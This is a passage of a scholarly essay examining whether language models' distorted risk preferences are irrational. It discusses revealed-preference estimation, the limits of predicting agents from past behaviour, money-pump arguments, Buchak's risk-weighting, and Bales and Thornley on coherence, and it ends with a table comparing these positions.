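In a follow-up paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' stated probabilities to estimate how they weigh different mistakes. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, F the loss from diagnosing illness in a healthy patient, and M the loss from missing an illness. If the model can only diagnose illness or rule it out, it minimises expected loss by diagnosing illness when pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M). If a model starts diagnosing illness when its stated probability is 20%, its decisions therefore imply that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. But if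 it believes that the probability in those cases is 50%, the same decisions imply that the two mistakes are equally bad.

The models in this study could also defer the decision, so the researchers estimated a third cost, for deferring. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They report that the fitted costs helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve if its costs changed, even though no model was fully consistent. The fitted costs also described the models' actions much better than the models' own statements about costs did. All the models had difficulty adopting a set of costs when told to.

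This success was harder to achieve than predicting held-out answers, because it required predicting the effect of a change. But the predictions stay within one kind of medical decision. The formula also has no weighting function, so if a model distorted its probabilities, the distortion would appear as a different ratio of costs. Yamin and colleagues found that their results changed little when they asked for the probabilities in other ways or added noise to them. That makes the estimates more credible but does not rule out a systematic distortion.

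### What past behaviour can rule out

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that maximises expected utility according to its own causal model. They assume the agent is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it has been observed. Many causal models can make the same predictions about that environment but different predictions about another, and the observer does not know which model the agent uses.

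In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It will now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level without the drug. Among them, everyone given A recovered, and half of those given B did. We might therefore expect the AI to choose A.

But the data do not show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The agent could believe that all of them would recover with a given treatment or that none would, so its expected recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% with A and from 20% to 80% with B. Since the ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

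The general condition is simple when the agent has no other information about the case and its decisions do not affect how often the fixed value occurs. Let q be the share of original cases that already had that value, and let a and b be the average utilities of two decisions in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest possible expected utility of the first decision is qa, and the highest possible expected utility of the second is qb + (1 − q). The observer can rule out the second decision exactly when

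qa > qb + (1 − q), or equivalently a − b > (1 − q)/q.

At q = 0.4, the difference would have to be more than 1.5, which is impossible on this scale. At q = 0.8, it would have to be more than 0.25, so the actual difference of 0.5 between the treatments would rule out B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition cannot be improved without further assumptions. Whenever it fails for every alternative, the decision in question is the best one under at least one causal model that fits all the observations.

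Observing the agent in several environments or learning about the new patients can narrow the ranges. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, no matter how much earlier behaviour is available.

The limits are wider when the agent is not ideal. If it overlooks small differences in utility, the observer can rule out only decisions that are worse by some margin. The agent may also have learned a goal that only resembles the one the observer measures. In the medical example, the advantage of A over B could be as low as −0.4 in the agent's view. If the agent pursues its own idea of health, and we know only that this idea agrees with at least 90% of measured recoveries, the lower limit falls to −0.64. If we don't know how the agent's idea of health relates to measured recovery, the limit falls to −1, and past behaviour rules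 nothing out.

The theorems assume expected utility, but distorting probabilities would not always change their conclusions. When the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, an agent with rank-dependent utility values a treatment at w(p), where p is the chance of success the agent assigns to it. Since w rises with p, the agent prefers the treatment it thinks more likely to succeed, as an expected utility maximiser would, and the observer can rule out the same decisions. With three or more possible outcomes, the distortion can change the agent's choice, so the observer needs to know w to calculate the right limits. Even then, the observer would not know how the agent expects the other 60% of patients to respond to the treatments.

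## Whether a structured violation is irrational

Being able to predict a system's choices well from its utility function and distortion does not settle whether it chooses badly. Its choices may be incoherent, meaning that no utility function over the stated outcomes fits them. They may leave it with less of what it is trying to get. Or they may be errors by its own standards, which it would try to correct if it detected how its choices conflict.

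An agent can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. An agent that wants to be poor and always takes the smaller sum of money is coherent and serves its ends well. An agent that shows the common ratio effect is incoherent, but how much it loses depends on what it wants. If it wants as much money as possible on average, it gives up an average of 200 whenever it takes a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. If it also cares about the risk of getting nothing, the average is the wrong measure of its loss. Some people who understand the conflict between the two choices in the effect still stand by both.

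### A money pump from the common ratio example

The best-known argument that incoherence defeats an agent's own ends is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. The agent described earlier, whose utility equals money and whose risk function is r(p) = p/(2 − p), values the sure 3,000 at 3,000, the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,667, the 20% chance of 4,000 at 444 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at 429. A fixed fee lowers any of these values by the amount of the fee.

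Suppose the agent holds the 25% chance of 3,000, which pays out if a draw succeeds. A trader offers, for a fee of 10, to replace the 3,000 prize with an 80% chance of 4,000. The agent would then hold a 20% chance of 4,000, which it values at 434 after the fee, so it accepts. If the draw succeeds, the trader offers to replace the 80% chance of 4,000 with a sure 3,000 for a fee of 100. The agent accepts again, because it would keep 2,900 after the fee and values the 80% chance at only 2,667. It ends up with the original 3,000 prize but has paid 110 in fees. If the draw fails, it wins nothing and has paid 10. Either way, it would have done better to refuse both trades.

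The pump depends on several assumptions about the agent:

- It treats a 25% chance of an 80% chance as a 20% chance. People often don't. When Kahneman and Tversky presented the second choice in two stages and asked for a decision before the first stage, 78% chose the 3,000. Someone who thinks this way would refuse the first trade.
- After the draw, it considers only what can still happen, so it chooses as if someone had simply offered it 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000.
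- It will pay at least a small amount for something it strictly prefers.
- It does not anticipate the second offer.

Paying both fees also doesn't prove a distortion. The noisy expected utility maximiser described earlier will pay both about a third of the time if the fees are too small to affect its choices and the draw succeeds.

### Planning ahead

An agent that anticipates the second offer avoids this money pump. It knows that after a successful draw it will pay 100 for the sure 3,000, so accepting the first trade gives it a 25% chance of 2,890 and otherwise a loss of 10. It values that gamble at 404, less than the 429 it assigns to what it already holds, so it refuses the trade.

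In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends expected utility theory as a requirement of rationality and describes a money pump that works on agents who plan ahead. To apply it to this example, suppose the agent has a 20% chance of 4,000, split into a first draw that succeeds 25% of the time and then an 80% chance of 4,000. A trader announces that if the first draw succeeds, the agent may swap the 80% chance for a sure 3,000, free of charge. The agent knows it would accept, so it now effectively has a 25% chance of 3,000, which is worth 429 to it. The trader then offers to withdraw the swap for a fee of 10. The agent pays, because a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 434 to it after the fee. It could have kept that same chance for free by declining both offers.

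*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay defending violations of independence, claims that an agent that plans ahead is immune to money pumps because it never forms a plan it will abandon. This is true of the simple pump but not of Gustafsson's, where the agent carries out a plan that includes paying to protect itself from its own later choice. The essay partly concedes this when it grants that such an agent may settle for a plan that looks inferior from the start.

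Gustafsson has a similar argument for the Allais paradox. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two lotteries the agent will hold. On heads it gets an 11% chance of 1 million. On tails it gets a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. After heads, an agent with the usual Allais preferences would pay to exchange its lottery for a 10% chance of 5 million, and after tails it would pay to exchange its lottery for a sure 1 million. But before the toss, the agent has a 5% chance of 5 million, a 50% chance of 1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. An agent that plans ahead can see that it will pay for an exchange that doesn't change these overall chances, so it will pay a smaller fee now to prevent the exchange from being offered.

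### Keeping to a plan and counting past risks

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another way out in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently at a later step. In Gustafsson's pump, it would plan to keep the long shot, pay nothing, and refuse the sure 3,000 after a successful draw. "On The Independence Axiom" supports this with a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. An agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and chooses at each step by considering only what can still happen. A resolute agent meets only the first condition.

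Gustafsson argues that resolute choice loses its appeal when we consider the later step. The agent may still prefer the sure 3,000 and choose against that preference, even though the reasons for the plan no longer apply. It may have changed its preferences to fit the plan, but if it has to do that to avoid a loss, the original preferences seem defective. Or the plan may have made it unable to accept the 3,000. The ability to bind itself is then an additional option that the description of the problem should include, and the trader can attach a cost to it.

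This last reply is weaker against a designed system than against a person. An engineer could build a system that carries out its plans automatically and loses nothing by doing so. Gustafsson can still describe a situation in which committing to a plan is impossible or requires a sacrifice, but such a system might never encounter it. The argument then depends on the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in some possible situation, however unlikely.

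The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent may take past risks into account. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either of them outright. After the coin has come up for Abigail, she wants Abigail to have it, even though what happens from then on is the same as if she had given Abigail the treat without a toss. Similarly, an agent that has survived a 75% risk of getting nothing might still take that risk into account when it chooses between 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000. It would then keep the chance of 4,000, as it preferred to do before the draw, and so pay no fees.

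Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes, and the mother's preferences involve no violation. This reply is harder to make for the lottery, because it is unclear why 3,000 should be worth less after a risk that did not materialise. But Machina's view implies a prediction that researchers could test on a language model by describing a successful first stage in the prompt and then offering the remaining choice. If past risks affect the model's choices, it should choose the 80% chance of 4,000 more often than when it is given the same choice with no history.

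Another objection to money pumps is that an endless series of offers could exploit even an expected utility maximiser. Suppose each trade brings more money, but accepting all of them means returning everything and paying a penalty. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require a forward-looking agent to accept every trade. If it did, the agent would know that accepting the first trade led to the penalty, and would refuse it.

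### Buchak's case for weighting worse outcomes

An agent choosing a means to its ends has to judge how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Buchak, who defends risk-weighted expected utility, argues that the agent also has to decide how far a gain in the better outcomes makes up for a loss in the worse ones. Expected utility theory requires the agent to settle this by comparing averages. But an agent that chooses once receives one outcome, not the average, and two gambles with the same average may differ greatly in their worst outcome or spread. Buchak concludes that the weight an agent gives to worse outcomes is up to the agent, just as its utilities are.

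On this view, the agent in the money pump knows it has an 80% chance of getting 4,000. It counts the improvement from nothing to 4,000 at only two thirds of its full value because it might not get the 4,000. Buchak also accepts stochastic dominance, which weights of this kind always satisfy.

Defenders of independence reply that only one of a lottery's possible outcomes will happen. An agent that wins the draw no longer faces the 75% chance of nothing, and the prize is irrelevant to an agent that loses. "On The Independence Axiom" compares the shared part of two lotteries to a safety net that makes it reasonable to take more risk elsewhere. The comparison fails because a safety net has to be there when the gamble fails, and in the Allais lotteries an agent that draws the 1% chance of nothing can't fall back on the 89% chance of 1 million. Buchak does not need the comparison, since she holds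 that agents may care about the spread of their possible outcomes even though only one will happen.

The most serious criticism is that the agent can be willing to pay to avoid information that is true, free and relevant. Suppose it can choose now between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, or wait for the draw and choose afterwards, at no cost. If it chooses now, it takes the 20% chance of 4,000, which it values at 444. If it waits, it knows that it will take the 3,000 after a successful draw, so it values waiting at only 429. It would therefore pay up to about 16 to choose before learning the result. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to do this, provided that learning the information does not itself change the outcomes.

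Buchak accepts that an agent like hers can be right to turn down free information. This position is consistent, but it has the serious drawback that the agent distrusts its own better-informed judgement, even though its tastes have not changed and nobody has deceived it. This criticism is stronger than the simple money pump because it doesn't require a trader or an agent that fails to look ahead. It still assumes that the agent will consider only what can still happen once it has the information, so a resolute agent could accept the information and keep to its plan. Buchak's view is therefore easiest to defend for agents that either make isolated choices or can carry out a plan made in advance.

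In 2017 the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different objection, that no choice is isolated from the other risks in an agent's life. Suppose our agent's other savings are equally likely to be 0, 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 90,000, whatever happens in the lottery. If the agent applies r to its total wealth, the 80% chance of 4,000 adds 3,151 to its valuation and the sure 3,000 adds 3,000. It now takes the gamble, and it still prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000, so the common ratio effect has disappeared. An agent that shows the effect must either have few other risks or be considering the lottery separately from them. Considering it separately may be convenient, but Buchak's defence of caring about one's overall prospects does not support it.

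### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

If incoherence makes a system worse off, we might expect developers or training to remove it from capable systems. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument that advanced AI will therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects the argument's three assumptions, which are that a money pump supports each of the four axioms, that advanced AI will not be open to such pumps, and that knowing it maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour.

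No money pump supports the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and would still pay a penny if the risk were 0.01%. This behaviour is strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. The lack of a money pump for continuity matters for the general argument, but it doesn't help an agent that shows the common ratio effect, because that effect violates independence, which a money pump does support.

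Bales's objection to the assumption that AI will avoid money pumps also applies to violations of independence. Being open to exploitation does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and can offer the right trades. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose money to a liar or to a trader who knows more. Making an agent coherent also takes effort that could improve it in other ways. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences just as a mixture of orderings can, yet they survive in competitive markets.

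The assumption about prediction fails because any behaviour maximises expected utility if nothing limits the utility function, as with the redescribed outcomes discussed earlier. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a different item at each moment, so its trades could still maximise expected utility.

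Bales ends with the weaker claim that development will push AI towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to the view in the title of Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Bales also takes up the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that an AI that avoids every pump humans can operate may look like an expected utility maximiser in most of its dealings with us, even if a more capable agent could still exploit it.

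A further reply to Bales is that a distortion can cost an agent money even when nobody is trying to exploit it, as when the agent takes 3,000 instead of a gamble worth 3,200 on average. If training rewards average performance, it will penalise that choice. Newer models have moved towards expected value, which fits this explanation, although learning to calculate could also produce the change. Such pressure would apply only to the choices that training includes, and it would favour the highest average reward, which is a stricter standard than satisfying the axioms.

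### Whether any theorem requires coherence

Yudkowsky (2019) made a much stronger claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The essay describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that all lead to the same core properties, on the idea that an agent without them will defeat its own purposes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, but does not address losses. Dutch book arguments, which are money pumps made of bets, show that certain agents will accept a sure loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

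Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent may prefer neither a Fabergé egg nor a lost wedding album to the other. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. An agent that still has no preference after the dollar is added has what philosophers call a preferential gap. Someone could lead this agent to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But the agent can prevent this by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided the agent plans ahead and its strict preferences are transitive.

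Gustafsson's reply assumes that past options cannot affect which choice is rational now, and uses this rule to construct a money pump that an agent with preferential gaps cannot avoid. Thornley answers that the rule may be a good principle for judging agents but is doubtful as a prediction about machines, which could easily record the options they have refused. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI will behave, but does not argue the point in detail.

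Readers of Thornley's essay also objected to its title. One commenter wrote that the cited theorems clearly concern coherence, and that a powerful AI could violate the axioms in some trivial case that never arises. Thornley replied that the essay targeted the weaker claim that every agent that does not maximise expected utility will choose an inferior strategy in some situation. Thornley is right that the step from incoherence to loss requires assumptions about how agents choose over time, and the replies to the money pump argument challenge those same assumptions. The dispute over the word "theorem" therefore matters little here.

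However, Thornley's argument does little to defend a stable distortion. Thornley says that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms depend on completeness. That is true for the strongest versions of independence that Gustafsson defends, but the common ratio effect, with strict preferences in both choices, violates a weaker version, and Gustafsson's pump for that version does not assume completeness. The policy of remembering refused options also requires the agent to act against a preference in this case, as any resolute agent does. In the simple pump, the agent gave up a 25% chance of 3,000. To avoid ending up with the same chance less two fees, it must keep the 80% chance of 4,000 after the draw, even though it then strictly prefers 3,000 less the fee.

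Incomplete preferences are more relevant to mixtures of orderings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that when a fully rational agent has several utility functions that can disagree, forcing it to choose between options it cannot compare makes its rationality look limited. If a language model picks the egg in 60% of runs and the album in 40%, and an extra dollar changes neither share, the answers may come from two rankings that disagree strongly. Responding this way could be reasonable when the model must choose and neither ranking has priority, but not if it switches rankings halfway through a task and uses resources to undo its own work.

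### Whether the underlying utility function has authority

Behavioural economists often treat a distortion as a performance error, like a slip in arithmetic. On this view, u represents what the agent wants and w a failure to pursue it properly. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker turned this idea into a procedure for giving advice. The adviser uses prospect theory to estimate a person's utilities from their choices, discards the probability weights, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

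The recommendation depends on how the adviser divided the choices between u and w. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, u(x) = x^0.88, and the corrected agent takes the 80% chance of 4,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000. But, as shown earlier, taking the square root of both u and w changes none of the predicted choices between gambles with one prize. With the resulting u(x) = x^0.44, the corrected agent takes the sure 3,000 and the 25% chance of 3,000. Each version treats a different one of the agent's original choices as an error. If a researcher used the wrong version to correct a language model, the model's new choices would be coherent but might be further from its goals than the original ones. Andrews's proposal to train models directly against axiom violations has the same ambiguity.

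Better data can settle the shape of u, but not whether u deserves priority. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make this the main point of their criticism of the inner rational agent. Economists who correct choices in this way assume that, without psychological interference, a person would have stable preferences that satisfy the axioms. Infante and colleagues argue that nobody has described reasoning that would produce such preferences. They imagine a cafeteria customer with perfect information, attention and self-control who still feels more like eating cake when it is at the front of the display. This customer has made no mistake in reasoning, so removing mistakes would not reveal a preference independent of the display.

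The criticism applies with more force to a language model. People's spending, complaints and regrets provide independent evidence of what they want, but a model's fitted utility function may be only one half of a convenient formula. Still, the criticism does not show that the inner agent is absent. If researchers could change a model's distortion without changing its utilities, and if those utilities then guided its behaviour in other tasks, they would have a reason to give u some authority. That evidence would show that the model has separable parts, but it would not establish that the model ought to follow one of them.

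The model's own standards could provide a basis for judging whether a violation is irrational, which the formula does not. Researchers could show a model both of its answers, explain why no utility function fits them, and ask whether it would change either one. If it always revised the same answer, and then chose accordingly in new lotteries without a reminder, that would be good evidence that the original choice was an error by its own standards. Agreement in a single conversation would be weak evidence, because a model may accept the last argument it read. The test should also include an argument for keeping both answers, such as Buchak's.

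### Distortion as a good use of limited computation

A distortion can also be the best that an agent with limited resources can do. Bales discusses work by Iris van Rooij and co-workers on the difficulty of maximising expected utility. If an agent describes the world in fine detail, the number of possible states grows so quickly that no computer could do the calculation. The agent can use a coarser description or an approximation, but it will then make some errors, and these may follow a pattern.

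The earlier account of imprecise numbers shows how a systematic error can be useful. In that account, the agent shows the common ratio effect because it moves its noisy estimates of probabilities towards a typical value. If the noise and the probabilities it usually encounters both follow bell curves on the log-odds scale, this adjustment minimizes the average squared error. With β = 0.6, the error is 40% lower than if the agent took the noisy signal at face value. Removing the adjustment would remove the distortion but make the estimates less accurate.

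This defence holds only if the agent really faces the limit, its adjustment suits the situations it usually meets, and greater accuracy would take more resources than it is worth. These conditions are plausible when a model has to answer with a single token or estimate probabilities from a long description, but much less so when the question states the probabilities and the model has room to multiply two numbers. In Mikaelson and colleagues' study, most of the written answers that went against expected value contained a correct calculation of it, so a lack of computation does not excuse those choices, though a different attitude to risk or a consideration in the scenario might.

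If limited computation causes a distortion, more reasoning should shrink it. In the experiment on choosing and pricing gambles, most of the disagreement between the models' choices and their prices remained at the highest reasoning setting, so limited computation explains at most part of it.

### Verdicts on the four accounts

The positions disagree most about a stable distortion. None implies the same verdict for every kind of violation, because random error, a mixture and constructed answers differ in whether the system has a preference that its choices could contradict.

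| Position | Stable distortion | Random error | Mixture of orderings | Answers constructed by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money pumps show irrationality (Gustafsson) | Irrational if it violates independence | The preferences may be rational, but the system carries them out badly | Each ranking may be rational, but switching between them can cause a sure loss | Irrational if the answers amount to conflicting strict preferences |
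| Worse outcomes may count for more (Buchak) | Permissible if it is an attitude to risk that respects dominance | A failure to act on the attitude | No defence, unless each ranking has its own purpose | No defence, because there is no stable attitude |
| Preferences may have gaps (Thornley) | No defence if both conflicting preferences are strict | No defence | Permissible if the rankings reflect a gap and the system avoids options worse than those it refused | Permissible only where the system has no strict preference |
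| Exploitation matters only if it is likely (Bales) | Possibly harmless in practice | Possibly harmless in practice | Possibly harmless, as with company boards | Depends on who controls the wording |
| Distortion is a performance error | An error, corrected by following u | An error, reduced by averaging or more careful choice | No correction until one ranking has authority | Nothing to restore |
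| No inner rational agent (Infante and colleagues) | A departure from u does not by itself show an error | An error if the system would disown the choice | No ranking has automatic priority | Not an error merely because context matters |
| Limited computation | Defensible if more accuracy would cost more than it gained | Defensible on the same condition | Defensible if reconciling the rankings would cost too much | Defensible as a shortcut if the losses are small |
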